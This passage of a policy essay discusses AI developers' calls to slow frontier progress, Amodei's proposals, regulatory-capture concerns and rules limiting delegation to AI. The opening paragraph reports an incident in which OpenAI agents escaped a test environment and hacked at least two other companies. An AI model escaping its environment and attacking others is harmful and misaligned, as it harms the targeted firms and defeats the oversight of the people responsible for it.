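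OpenAI unilaterally paused its model training for a short time after its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause. But pausing after an accident is easier than holding back for years while rivals advance.

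In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Such access would help with one of the problems Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, that competitors can't see what a firm does internally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

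*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Their support fits the test Henderson proposed for Frank's tax, that competitors who all lose from a race should welcome a limit that binds everyone. But this is weak evidence because a company gives up little by endorsing a limit that may never take effect.

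*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also slow the development of the most capable models and set speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors entirely by itself. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

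In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Karpf supports the idea of regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Whoever is ahead has an interest in a rule that keeps everyone in place. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rule, but it doesn't settle whether a limit is necessary.

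The developers' appeals are like Shermer's relief when cycling's governing body made helmets compulsory. Competitors can want a rule that none of them would follow alone. But the firms that use AI may not want to limit delegation. A handful of developers fear losing control of their systems, while the much larger number of firms that buy those systems mostly expect to save money. The developers also earn more when those firms delegate more.

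Amodei also thinks competition can reward restraint. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A tree gains nothing by staying short, but a bank that kept people answering its phones might win customers from banks that didn't.

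### Limits on delegation itself

Anthropic has also proposed economic policies that bear more directly on delegation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that they include wage insurance, which typically tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. If wage insurance raised the share of lost pay that workers recover from 30% to 60%, the seven firms would automate slightly more, 67% instead of 65%. But automation would do less harm, so the best joint share would rise from 35% to 50%, and the over-automation gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17.

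Some rules limit delegation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. A lender can't fully hand over such decisions just because a rival has, since the rule applies to both. But the rule is meant to protect loan applicants, and it doesn't limit how many clerks a bank can replace.

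The contract Hollywood's writers won after their 2023 strike barred studios from requiring them to use AI software. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't close the gap, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms. But the writers' union bargained with the major studios together, so the limit applied to rivals at the same time. American competition law largely exempts collective bargaining, so a union can sometimes obtain a limit that firms could not lawfully agree on among themselves. This would be hard to repeat in most offices, because few American office workers in private companies belong to a union, let alone one that negotiates with a whole industry.
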